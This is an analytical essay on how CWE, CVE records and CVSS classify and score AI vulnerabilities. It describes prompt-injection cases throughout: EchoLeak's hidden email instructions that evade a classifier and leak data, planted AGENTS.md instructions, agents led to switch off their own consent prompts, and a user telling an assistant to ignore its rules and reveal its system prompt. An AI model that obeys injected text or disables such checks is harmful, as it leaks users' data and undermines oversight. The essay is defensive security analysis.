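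This is a strong argument against expecting a guarantee, but it doesn't show that attacks must remain common. David C accepts that marking outside text can make attacks harder, and says only that there is a "good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way they can mitigate SQL injection. Still, a developer who reads "improper neutralization" could reasonably conclude that better neutralization would solve the problem, especially since MITRE rates sanitizing user input as highly effective.

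David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. CWE already has an entry for confused deputies, CWE-441, but David C argues that language models, unlike ordinary confused deputies, can't be fixed. He therefore recommends using safeguards outside the model to limit what the system can do. One rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, the email assistant couldn't forward the inbox while reading a stranger's message, because the stranger has no right to forward it.

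That tells the developer what to change, but the change makes the assistant less useful. A user who wants it to answer a stranger's question using old emails might have to find and approve those emails by hand. David C accepts that some systems can't tolerate the remaining risk and says these systems may not be a good use for language models.

### Does it matter where the behaviour comes from?

AI systems generally don't separate the "control plane", which directs a system, from the "data plane", which carries its content. In a 2024 post about the AI working group, Cisco emphasised that this complicates finding and managing their weaknesses. MITRE later played down the distinction between control and data in its research-gap note, because CWE describes most weaknesses as insecure behaviour, whatever its source.

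MITRE's position on whether learned behaviour belongs in CWE is a good one. An assistant that sends the inbox to a stranger is insecure whether a programmer wrote that step or the model learned it. The glossary defines a behaviour as an action a product takes, "typically" as implemented in code or represented by an algorithm, and the word "typically" allows for behaviour that comes from a model's weights.

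The position doesn't address David C's objection about repair. A developer can correct faulty code, but retraining may only make a learned behaviour rarer. With CWE-1427, for example, a developer can learn little about the repair from the behaviour alone. MITRE calls the consequences "entirely contextual" and gives examples ranging from a racial slur to running an attacker's code. The listed detection methods are attacking the product with known techniques and reviewing its design.

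Learned behaviour could count as a weakness even if "neutralization" is the wrong word for the mistake. The glossary also defines "reliance" as a security-relevant assumption that something has a certain property. Such an assumption can lead to weaknesses if nobody can guarantee the property. The glossary's example is a program that decides whom to admit by looking up the domain name for a visitor's network address, which an attacker can fake. An entry about relying on a language model to separate instructions from data would describe the email assistant's flaw well. The developer should not rely on the model to protect the inbox, even after the supplier retrains it.

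### More AI entries

According to MITRE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)*, the AI working group exists to find and fill gaps in CWE's coverage of AI weaknesses. Members first decide whether a submission is within scope. MITRE's detailed form requires a short summary of the mistake, ways to prevent it or limit the damage, and an example, and recommends listing several publicly reported vulnerabilities where possible. An entry about unverified training data could meet these requirements more easily than one about data poisoning in general.

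The form's list of life-cycle phases doesn't include training, but CWE 5.0's new AI phases can fill that gap. MITRE's (2026) test data for the new format includes the label "Attack-Focused" for alternative names. An entry could therefore be named after the mistake and list "data poisoning" as an alternative name, so that people searching for that term would find it.

A broad entry for poisoning could become what MITRE calls a "loose composite", a list of different weaknesses that people think of as one. One developer might take data from an unknown source, another might let too many employees edit the dataset, and a third might retrain a chatbot on customers' messages without reviewing them. Each would need a different fix, so separate entries would help them more.

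More CWE entries would therefore be worthwhile for mistakes in choosing data, reusing models and exposing outputs, but less so for jailbreaks, where the advice might only be to train the model better. MITRE says that a pillar or class might still apply when a weakness unique to AI has no entry of its own. An analyst can record that broader entry, but a developer learns very little from a pillar such as "Protection Mechanism Failure".

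### A separate list for AI

CVE, CWE and CVSS can be useful for AI, but Pispa and Halunen, in *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy* (2024), argue that AI differs enough to need a more detailed classification. They propose classifying each vulnerability in three steps. The analyst first chooses the phase of the AI system's life cycle that the vulnerability affects: development, training or deployment. The next step is to choose which attributes it undermines from a list of accuracy, fairness, privacy, reliability, resiliency, robustness and safety. Finally, the analyst rates how far exploitation could take the system from its creator's intentions:

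| Level | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no effect | Other safeguards correct the error |
| 2 | The system works, but less well | Less accurate predictions |
| 3 | The system stops working | An attacker overloads it |
| 4 | Unintended actions within its normal bounds, which the attacker can't direct | A car drives erratically |
| 5 | Unintended actions within its normal bounds, which the attacker directs | A lender's system approves the loans an attacker chooses |
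| 6 | Actions outside its bounds, which the attacker can't direct | It corrupts connected databases |
| 7 | Actions outside its bounds, which the attacker directs | An attacker installs software on the machine running it |

Pispa and Halunen applied the taxonomy to a 2018 attack in which altered traffic signs fooled image classifiers. They assigned it to deployment and listed accuracy and safety as the affected attributes. They rated it level 3 because a car that misreads a stop sign as a speed limit won't necessarily accelerate to that speed. But they described the effect as undirected actions within normal bounds, which is level 4 in their list. Elsewhere they use level 3 for an attack that disables a car's collision-avoidance system, which does match the list. They also say the scale starts at zero, although the list starts at one. With these inconsistencies, two analysts could easily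 give the same flaw different levels.

More seriously, none of the three steps requires the analyst to identify a mistake. Pispa and Halunen place sensitivity to adversarial examples in the deployment phase, when attackers exploit it, although a classifier acquires it in training. A developer might therefore overlook adversarial training as a possible remedy. Knowing the phase is more useful for a poisoned dataset, which they assign to training. Their taxonomy also covers the biased recruitment tool, as a fairness problem caused by unrepresentative training data, even though no attacker is involved.

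Both worked examples are attacks from academic papers. The researchers explain that public databases didn't contain all the information they needed to classify vulnerabilities in products. Applying the taxonomy to products would therefore require better records than were available. The examples also don't show whether different analysts would classify real reports consistently.

A separate list would also be harder to adopt. Cisco argues that companies can handle AI weaknesses through CWE because they already use it when they develop software and respond to incidents. An analyst with two lists would have to decide which one covered an AI product's ordinary code.

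### Recording only the missing control

Another option is to record the missing safeguard around the model rather than the model's behaviour. For the email assistant, this might be the missing authorisation check (CWE-862). This option gives the clearest instructions for repair and follows from David C's advice to put safeguards outside the model. It would also suit many reported flaws, since *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* counted about twice as many traditional flaws in the AI supply chain as direct adversarial threats.

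However, a record that listed only CWE-862 wouldn't show that the attack depended on a language model, so someone looking for products exposed to prompt injection would miss it. David C compares the current situation to the years before 2010, when many websites adopted SQL databases without protecting them against injection, and warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow. Defenders would find it harder to see such a wave in CVE records if analysts recorded only the missing checks.

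A CNA could avoid this by listing both weaknesses. MITRE calls weaknesses a "composite" when they must all be present at once for a potential vulnerability to arise, so removing any one of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. The email assistant fits because the leak requires both a model that obeys the stranger and an application that doesn't check what the model does. The record would show how the attack worked, and the application's developer could fix the flaw by adding the check.

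Jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text are harder to handle this way. The nearest missing control is usually a check on the model's output, which CWE-1426 covers. But that check may depend on a trained model too. At DEF CON it depended on WildGuard, and the security engineer found general ways around it.

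## What do published CVE records show about AI products?

CVE records have no field that marks a vulnerability as AI-related. A CNA can mention a language model in the description or choose an AI-specific weakness type, but many do neither. People who count AI vulnerabilities therefore have to decide which records to include, and their choices differ widely.

### The AISec 2025 study

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, a paper from the October 2025 AISec workshop, covers about 128,000 CVEs disclosed from 2021 to 2025. The researchers used a group of AI agents to sort them into "Non-AI", "AI Supply Chain" and "Adversarial AI". One agent proposes a class for a record and another criticises the proposal. The supply-chain class holds traditional vulnerabilities in the software used to build and run AI, so the PyTorch flaw would belong there. The adversarial class holds attacks on the AI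 itself, such as prompt injection.

The agents put about 1.05% of the records (roughly 1,340) in the supply-chain class and 0.52% (roughly 670) in the adversarial class. Because these classes are so small, even a low error rate can badly distort their counts. If the agents had wrongly put 0.5% of the non-AI records in the adversarial class, about 630 of its 670 records would be mistakes. It is fairly safe to conclude that AI-related records are a small minority, but the two-to-one ratio of supply-chain to adversarial records is less certain.

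The agents also matched the adversarial records to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. CNAs had disclosed more adversarial flaws since 2024, but some types of attack were still underrepresented. The researchers called for more detailed reports and more work on those types. That work may not produce many more records, because the CVE rules exclude some of these attacks, such as most ways of getting past a spam filter.

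The researchers also recommended that future studies use the full advisories that CVE records link to. This could change the results considerably, because a classifier can't detect prompt injection from a description that doesn't mention a model.

### Why the totals differ

Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) counts four AI-related CVEs in 2024, while *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counts 1,583.

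Fluency Security, which sells security software, looked only for flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations and found four, all involving prompt injection. Four seems too few even by its own definition. CVE-2024-11394, for instance, is a flaw in how Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used AI library, loads model files.

Girnus and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro found 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025 by searching for keywords and having a language model check the matches. Just over half (3,127) concerned graphics chips and other AI hardware, including NVIDIA's drivers. A driver flaw may matter as much to someone who plays games on a chip as to a company that trains models on it. Without the hardware flaws, 2,959 CVEs remain, or about 1.3% of all CVEs from those years. The AISec study found a similar share, 1.57%, but it covered different years and may have treated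 hardware differently.

AI's share of CVEs also depends on how many other CVEs there are. Girnus and colleagues forecast 2,800 to 3,600 AI-related CVEs for 2026 and suggested that these could exceed 5% of the total. But the total had already passed 100,000 by mid-November, so 5% would be more than 5,000. Even 3,600 would be a smaller share than the 4.42% they found for 2025, although the number of AI-related CVEs would have grown by two thirds.

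Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* counts by vendor and covers more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 AI vendors. This method is simple, but it can miss AI features in products from other companies, such as GitLab.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, used a much stricter test, counting a flaw only if exploiting it requires a language model to act. They found 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI. Five researchers independently labelled each one and then discussed their disagreements. They judged 2,772 to be unrelated to language models. Another 75 were in software that uses language models, but an attacker could exploit them without the model doing anything. Only the remaining 41, or 1.4%, met the test.

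The Transformers flaw fails this test because the code in a malicious file runs when a program loads the file, before the model has produced any output. A flaw in Langroid, a framework for building AI agents, passes because an attacker gets an agent to write a malicious expression, which Langroid then evaluates as code.

| How the model takes part | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| It writes code or an expression that the application runs | 20 |
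| It writes a database query that the application runs | 7 |
| It chooses a tool, or the inputs to a tool, for a privileged action | 7 |
| It produces content that the application displays unsafely | 4 |
| It produces output that the application parses or passes on unsafely | 3 |

The count of 41 is deliberately cautious because Ma and colleagues left out cases with too little evidence. In an earlier dataset of vulnerabilities in the language-model supply chain, a similar share needed the model (11 out of 1,229).

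All 41 flaws also had patches, which Ma and colleagues used to test whether AI agents could repair the vulnerable software. To avoid random variation, their tests replayed a fixed malicious model output instead of generating a new one each time. A patch could therefore pass by making the application handle that output safely, without making the model any harder to manipulate. This supports the CVE working group's impression that most reportable problems are in applications. But it doesn't show that model-level flaws are rare, because a flaw with no patch in the application is less likely to get a CVE identifier.

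### How often CNAs use the AI weakness types

CIRCL's copy of MITRE's entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, listed 29 CVE records on 17 November 2026. Six days later, the tracking site vuln.today listed only 17 under the same entry, so neither count is definitive.

At least one of the 17 records is probably misclassified. It concerns a Johnson Controls tool that an attacker can trick into loading the wrong file, and its summary doesn't mention a language model. The CWE entry for unsafe search paths is CWE-427, so someone may have typed an extra digit.

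As of May 2026, another tracker listed seven records under MITRE's CWE-1427, at least four of them for Salesforce products. With so few records, one company's habits can noticeably change the total.

On 9 May 2026, the same tracker listed three records under CWE-1426, MITRE's entry for unvalidated output. Two were for the messaging platform Mattermost and one was for GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. CNAs had used the entry even though MITRE discouraged its use. One of the Mattermost records is titled "Channel member objects leak read status", which doesn't suggest that a generative model was involved. There is even less evidence for the other two AI entries. CWE-1039 has the Windows Hello flaw, and CWE-1434 had no clear example when MITRE published it.

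Prompt injection is much more common in published records than these numbers suggest, because CNAs often file it under older weakness types. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related software. After excluding packages that had little to do with language models, they read a random sample of 100 advisories and found 18 that involved prompt injection. Five of the 18 listed command injection (CWE-77) and four listed cross-site scripting (CWE-79). No other weakness type appeared more than three times among the 18, so at most three could have listed CWE-1427.

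MITRE's advice in CWE-1426 to use CWE-77 may have contributed to this. But the older types also describe real mistakes. In 13 of the 18 advisories, the application also handled the model's output unsafely, gave the model too much power, or both. A CNA that lists CWE-79 for such a flaw correctly identifies what the developer should fix, even if this makes the prompt injection harder to find.

Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that four injection types accounted for 27 of the 41 vulnerabilities that needed a model: code injection (CWE-94), SQL injection (CWE-89), command injection (CWE-77) and the broad parent entry for injection (CWE-74).

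Shifat and colleagues conclude that language-model software has inherited established weaknesses, and they find no evidence of new ones. This reasonably describes the advisories, but it depends partly on the labels CNAs chose. If CNAs habitually choose familiar types, a new kind of weakness will look like an old one. Shifat and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that GitHub's advisories have no structured way to show whether a model was involved. They recommend combining CWE with OWASP's list of ten risks for language-model applications, which includes prompt injection and excessive agency.

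Only 664 of the 6,086 CVEs in Girnus and colleagues' data had a weakness type. Cross-site scripting was the most common type among them, ahead of code injection and unsafe deserialization, but those 664 may not be typical of the rest.

### Can a reader tell the model's part from the application's?

Individual records vary a great deal in how well they explain this. CVE-2026-126767, one of the 29 records under MITRE's CWE-1427, covers REMS, a monitoring tool from OpsTree that has a chat assistant with a hidden system prompt. The record's description explains that a logged-in user can tell the assistant to ignore its rules and reveal that prompt, and it identifies the part of REMS that accepts the message.

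The record shows that the model didn't follow its developer's instructions, but it doesn't identify the model, what REMS should have done differently, or a fixed version. If the assistant uses another company's model, a change to that model could make the record's list of affected versions wrong.

The record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI agent, has almost the opposite problem. CVE-2026-123653 names the vulnerable function, its file and the exact code change that fixes it. But the description gives the flaw's effect only as "improper neutralization of input used for llm prompting", without specifying where the attacker puts the text or what the model then does. The name of a linked file suggests that the attacker plants instructions in AGENTS.md, a file that gives instructions to coding agents, and can get the agent to run commands.

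The product's name could also lead readers to blame DeepSeek's models, although the record lists the vendor as "esengine". The list of affected versions starts at 2.0, so it omits version 1.17.8, which is named in the linked report. That version is probably affected, because the description covers versions "up to 2.52.0", but a tool that reads only the list might miss it.

Salesforce's record for CVE-2025-10875, a flaw in Anypoint Code Builder, gives even less detail. Its description mostly repeats MITRE's name for CWE-1427 and adds that the flaw "allows Code Injection" in versions before 1.11.6. That is enough for customers to know they should update, which matters most, but a developer who wants to avoid the same mistake can't tell whether the model wrote malicious code, ran it or only passed it on.

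Links can fill such gaps if readers can open them. CIRCL's copy of the record for the 2024 GitLab flaw marks the links to GitLab's discussion and the original bug report as requiring permission. Vendors have good reasons to restrict exploit details, but readers then have to rely on the public description alone to understand the flaw.

The record for CVE-2026-46580 in Eclipse Theia, a framework for building programming tools, describes the problem more fully. According to CIRCL's copy, attackers could combine the flaw with AI chat features that Theia left available in untrusted workspaces. They could then steal data through images in the chat or run commands through task definitions. The record also lists two weakness types, CWE-1427 for the prompt and CWE-829 for including functionality from an untrusted source.

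OpenHuman, a desktop assistant, had a flaw very similar to the one in the imaginary email assistant. According to vuln.today's machine-written summary, on its page for MITRE's CWE-1427, an attacker could send text to a connected Gmail account and get background agents to forward the victim's email. OpenHuman had an approval step, but it treated anything an agent did outside a live chat as already approved, so the application skipped the approval when the model followed the attacker's text.

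An approval step can fail if the model controls its settings. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools included a tool that asked for consent before running commands, but an attacker's prompt could get the agent to set an option that turned off the consent request. MoviePilot, a media tool, had a similar option that let its agent bypass a list of forbidden commands. A record that lists only "prompt injection" would omit this mistake, which is the one developers of other agents could most easily learn from.

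### What the records leave out

The supplier of a hosted service can fix a flaw without telling anyone, and outsiders can't easily check whether the supplier should have published a CVE record. Given OpenAI's policy on server-side issues, a low number of CVEs for ChatGPT would be poor evidence that it has few flaws.

CVE records also leave out refused reports and flaws outside CVE's scope, so most jailbreaks, hallucinations and cases of bias don't appear, however common or harmful they are. NVIDIA accepts that AI models have new kinds of failure that "look like vulnerabilities", but it wants to reserve CVE identifiers for frameworks and applications. If CNAs follow its advice, CVE records will list AI flaws only in frameworks and applications, so they can't count as independent evidence that models are safe.

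Existing CVE records partly reflect where people looked for vulnerabilities. AI-related CVEs rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, which Girnus and colleagues attribute to Google's audits of TensorFlow, its machine-learning library. Google had examined TensorFlow more carefully, and the library had not become more dangerous. A company that never audited its own library would have looked safer in these records.

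Open-source products are easier for outsiders to examine, and both Ma and colleagues and Shifat and colleagues studied only open-source software. Western databases may also underrepresent Chinese AI platforms, as Girnus and colleagues suspect. Eight of the 35 AI-related submissions to Trend Micro's bug bounty programme concerned the Chinese company Tencent. Thirty-five submissions are too few to estimate how many flaws are missing from those databases, especially since a few researchers could have sent in all eight Tencent reports.

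## How does CVSS score an AI flaw?

To score a vulnerability with CVSS, an analyst chooses a value for each metric in a fixed set, such as whether the attacker needs an account. These values form a vector, which a published method turns into a score. FIRST rates a score of 0 as none, 0.1 to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or more as critical. The same vector always gives the same score, so two analysts who score an AI flaw differently must have chosen different values.

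### The base metrics of version 3.1

CVSS version 3.1 has eight base metrics, which describe features of a vulnerability that don't change over time or from one customer to another. All except Scope have numerical constants.

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
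| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (if the scope changes, low is 0.68 and high is 0.5) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether anyone besides the attacker has to take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage reaches something under a different security authority | Unchanged or changed |
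| Confidentiality (C) | How much restricted information the attacker obtains | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can stop the product from working | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

A security authority is anything that controls access to a set of resources, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox (a closed-off area for running untrusted programs). If a flaw in a sandbox lets a program reach files outside it, the scope changes.

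The calculation starts by combining the last three constants into an impact sub-score, ISS:

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

The next two quantities are impact, which depends on scope, and exploitability:

- Impact if the scope is unchanged = 6.42 × ISS
- Impact if the scope is changed = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

If impact is zero or negative, the base score is 0. Otherwise, the base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if the scope is changed. The analyst caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place.

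The constants in the CVSS formula come from expert judgement. A FIRST working group assigned metric values and severity labels to real vulnerabilities, then worked with Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores roughly matched the labels. The group accepted deviations of up to half a point, so a combination of metric values it considered high could score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. NIST (2022) found that the equations represent the maintainers' expert opinion, but noted that nobody had any ground truth to base the measurements on.

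Two optional groups of metrics adjust the base score. Temporal metrics cover the state of exploit code, the available fixes and confidence in the report, and can only lower the score. Environmental metrics let a customer adapt the score to its own network, for example if it runs the product with fewer privileges than usual.

### EchoLeak, from vector to score

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later used that email as background for an answer, it could follow the instructions and leak confidential information to the attacker. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* explains that the attack needed only one email and no login, but had to get past several defences, including Microsoft's classifier for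 catching such injections. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the security company Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised the patch in May.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists two CVSS 3.1 vectors for the flaw, one from Microsoft and one from NVD. Both rate it as having network access, low complexity, no privileges required, no user interaction, a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of availability. They differ on scope and integrity.

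| Step | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and integrity | Changed, low | Unchanged, none |
| ISS | 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 1 = 0.6568 | 1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1 = 0.56 |
| Impact | 7.52 × 0.6278 − 3.25 × 0.6368¹⁵ ≈ 4.717 | 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.595 |
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.887 | 3.887 |
| Sum | 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) ≈ 9.29 | 3.595 + 3.887 ≈ 7.48 |
| Base score | 9.3, critical | 7.5, high |

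Scope accounts for more of the gap than integrity. NVD's score would have been 8.6 with only the scope changed and 8.2 with only integrity changed.

FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too. Here the vectors show where Microsoft and NVD disagreed, but neither gave its reasons in the record. Microsoft may have reasoned that Copilot was the vulnerable product and that the leaked emails and documents belonged to other products with their own access controls. NVD may have seen them all as parts of one service, Microsoft 365, with one system of permissions. FIRST counts a database as part of an application's scope if only that application uses it. A company's mailboxes exist whether or not it uses Copilot, so Microsoft's reading seems slightly better on this point.

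Microsoft may have counted the attacker's influence over Copilot's behaviour as a minor loss of integrity. NVD's analysts work from public information, and the record's description mentions only information disclosure.

Microsoft also included temporal metrics in its vector, listing the exploit code as "unproven" (0.91), the fix as "official" (0.95) and the report as "confirmed" (1). Multiplying the base score of 9.3 by these values gives about 8.04, which rounds up to 8.1. Microsoft's assessment at publication was therefore "high", but the record displays the base score, which is "critical".

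### What version 4.0 changes

FIRST released version 4.0 on 1 November 2023. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) splits the old complexity metric in two. Attack Complexity now covers only defences that the attacker must get around. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that arise naturally from how the product runs, such as two processes having to finish in a particular order. (It is also the closest that the base metrics come to describing an attack that works only sometimes.)

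Version 4.0 drops the Scope metric. Instead, the analyst rates confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent" systems that the attack also harms. User Interaction has three values (none, passive and active) instead of two.

The formula has gone too. Version 4.0 allows about 15 million combinations of base, threat and environmental values, which FIRST sorted into 270 groups of comparable severity. Experts compared vectors representing the groups, and FIRST used their answers to rank the groups and give each one a score in a lookup table. Five features determine a vector's group:

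| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Attack vector, privileges and user interaction | 3 |
| Attack complexity and attack requirements | 2 |
| Impact on the vulnerable system, combined with how much the customer needs each property | 5 |
| Impact on subsequent systems | 3 |
| Whether exploit code or real attacks exist | 3 |

Multiplying the levels gives 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270. The score in the lookup table belongs to the most severe vector in the group, and milder vectors in the same group get slightly less:

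Score = *G* − the average of (*G* − *Gᵢ*) × *dᵢ*/*Dᵢ*

Here *G* is the group's score and *Gᵢ* is the score of the next group down on feature *i*. The term *dᵢ* is the number of single-step changes between the vector and the group's most severe vector on that feature, and *Dᵢ* is the largest number possible within the group. The average leaves out any feature with no lower group.

Suppose an analyst applied this to EchoLeak, keeping Microsoft's values and treating Copilot and the mailbox as one system. The flaw would be at the most severe level for access, complexity and exploitation. Exploitation would be at that level because, under version 4.0, attacks are assumed to be happening unless someone enters evidence to the contrary. The impact on the vulnerable system would be at a middle level, for flaws that cause a high loss of confidentiality or integrity but not both. Within that level,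 the vector would be two steps below the most severe one, because the availability impact drops from high to low to none.

### Does the user of an assistant interact?

Microsoft and NVD both scored EchoLeak as requiring no user interaction. Aim Labs agreed, and Ravia (2025) called the attack "zero-click" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. TechRadar qualified this in *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*, writing that the attack worked without "(almost)" any user interaction.

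If Copilot uses the malicious email only when the victim asks it a question, the victim must act before the attack can succeed. CVSS 3.1 requires User Interaction to be scored as "required" if a user must "take some action" first, and FIRST's explanation also covers a process that a user starts. With that value, Microsoft's score would fall from 9.3 (critical) to 8.2 (high), and NVD's from 7.5 (high) to 6.5 (medium).

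Still, "none" seems closer to the purpose of the metric, which is to identify attacks that can succeed "solely at the will of the attacker". The victim doesn't have to click on anything, open the email or even know that it exists. The attacker can wait for the victim to ask the assistant a question, which someone who uses it all day will keep doing.

Version 4.0 handles this better because it separates "passive" from "active" interaction. Passive interaction is limited and involuntary, as when someone visits a web page that an attacker has altered. Asking an assistant a routine question is similar. The imaginary email assistant from earlier could have any of the three values, depending on its design. If it summarises each message as it arrives, the value is "none". If it reads the inbox only when the user asks for a summary, the value is "passive". If it asks for permission before it sends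 a file and the user agrees, the value is "active", because FIRST's examples include accepting a prompt or a security warning.

For an attack over the internet that needs no account, changing user interaction from "none" to "passive" moves the vector into a lower group, while changing it from "passive" to "active" only moves it down within that group. Adding a confirmation step could therefore lower the score less than one might expect, even though it gives the user a chance to stop the leak.

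Attack Complexity raises a similar question in version 4.0, where an analyst could defend either a high or a low value for EchoLeak. FIRST rates complexity as high if the attacker must circumvent "security-enhancing techniques", and an attacker using EchoLeak had to evade Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier. FIRST's examples are protections for a computer's memory, but the classifier would seem to qualify. But FIRST rates complexity as low if the attack needs no circumvention specific to the target, and an email that gets past the classifier at one company would presumably get past the same classifier at another.

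### Which system is the vulnerable one?

A prompt injection can involve a model, an application and a third product that holds the data. The analyst has to decide which of these make up the vulnerable system.

FIRST says a system is usually whatever serves a purpose from the customer's point of view. If one component works solely for another, the two count as a single system. A model that a company trained for its own email assistant and uses nowhere else is therefore part of the assistant. A general-purpose model that thousands of applications use through an API is probably a system of its own, which would make each application a subsequent system.

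Version 4.0 removes the metric that Microsoft and NVD disagreed about, but it doesn't settle their disagreement. An analyst who regards Copilot and the mailbox as one system will record a high loss of confidentiality in the vulnerable system. One who regards them as separate may record that loss in a subsequent system and only a low loss of integrity in Copilot. The two vectors belong to different groups. Unlike with version 3.1, a reader can at least see where each analyst thought the data was lost.

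A model is harder to score by itself than as part of an application. A CVSS base score should assume the reasonable worst case across the places where customers use the product. One company may use a general-purpose model to write jokes, while another connects it to a bank's payment system. If the analyst assumes the bank, almost any reliable prompt injection will look critical, and the scores won't help rank these flaws. If the analyst considers only the model, the attacker may have obtained nothing confidential. It makes more sense to score each application, where the analyst can see what the attacker would gain.

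### What is the integrity of an answer?

FIRST defines integrity as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information", but it describes the metric's possible values in terms of changing data, such as files. Those descriptions don't clearly fit a model's answer, which doesn't exist until the model produces it.

Suppose someone hides an instruction in an invoice, and an AI assistant then tells an accountant to pay the wrong bank account. The attacker hasn't altered any stored record, so the loss is "none" if CVSS's integrity metric covers only stored data. If the metric also covers the assistant's answer, the loss could be "high", since FIRST allows that value when an attacker can change only some information but the change has a direct, serious consequence. The second reading is better here because the accountant relies on the answer as she would on a file.

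This reading needs a limit, or every false statement by a chatbot would be a loss of integrity. CVSS measures the results of exploiting a vulnerability, so it excludes hallucinations that no attacker caused. Version 4.0 also refers to "unauthorized" modification of data, which suggests that jailbreaks could be treated differently from prompt injections. In the invoice case, a prompt injection lets an outsider control what the accountant reads, whereas someone who jailbreaks a model manipulates it to get an answer for themselves and isn't deceived.

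### A jailbreak with a score of zero

In the earlier example, a user persuades a chatbot to explain how to pick a lock. The attack works over the internet, and the attacker needs no special privileges and no help from anyone else. If it also works reliably, its exploitability is 3.887, the maximum and the same as EchoLeak's. But the attack causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. All three impact constants are therefore zero, so ISS is 1 − 1 × 1 × 1 = 0, impact is 0 and the base score is 0. The score is still 0 if the scope is changed, because impact is then about −0.22 and any negative impact also gives a score of 0.

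An analyst who wanted a higher score would have to argue that the jailbreak harms integrity. FIRST's description of a high integrity loss includes "a complete loss of protection", and the analyst could argue that the model's refusals are a protection. A low loss would raise the score to 5.3, and a high loss would raise it to 7.5, the same score NVD gave EchoLeak, which could expose a company's confidential email.

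In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) see this kind of problem as a reason to develop new metrics. They point out that attacks on language models often target the model's decisions and may not cause a data breach or an outage. They also argue that jailbreaks cannot easily be classified as technical vulnerabilities.

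One reply is that zero is the correct score. CVSS measures the severity of a security vulnerability, and FIRST lists threats to life or property, financial losses and public sentiment among the factors outside its scope. INCIBE-CERT's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* notes that version 3.1 emphasised the difference between severity and risk, and that nobody should use CVSS alone to assess risk. A security team that sees a score of 7.5 should be able to infer that an attacker can do something serious to a computer system or its data. If the same score could also mean that a chatbot had said something dangerous, the team would have to read every record to find the ones it needed to act on. A zero is also consistent with the first part of the CVE definition of a vulnerability.

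This reply is convincing about what CVSS means, but it doesn't help a developer decide which jailbreak to address first. A jailbreak that produces instructions for picking a lock and one that produces instructions for making a biological weapon would both score 0, labeled "none", so sorting reports by score would put both at the bottom. The developer needs a separate measure of harm, which some scoring methods made for AI are designed to provide.

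CVSS accounts for physical harm to a limited extent. Well before the current chatbots, critics complained that it ignored consequences for human life, for instance when a vulnerability affects a medical device. When FIRST published version 3.1, SecurityWeek reported that it included a framework for adding metrics, such as privacy and safety, alongside the official ones. In version 4.0, a supplier can state whether exploitation could injure someone, but this doesn't affect the score. A customer can also record a safety impact for its own installation, which can raise the customer's score.

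Neither option would help much in scoring a jailbreak. In version 4.0, a customer should record a safety impact only if the attack also harms the integrity or availability of the vulnerable system. The injury must also be predictable, and anything less than a major injury counts as negligible. A hacked surgical robot could meet these conditions, but a chatbot that gives a stranger dangerous instructions probably doesn't, and one that discriminates against job applicants certainly doesn't.

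### How consistently do people apply CVSS?

Disagreements like the one over EchoLeak are common for ordinary software too. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score common types of vulnerability with version 3.1. The participants disagreed about Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, even for familiar flaws such as cross-site scripting. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% gave at least one a different severity rating.

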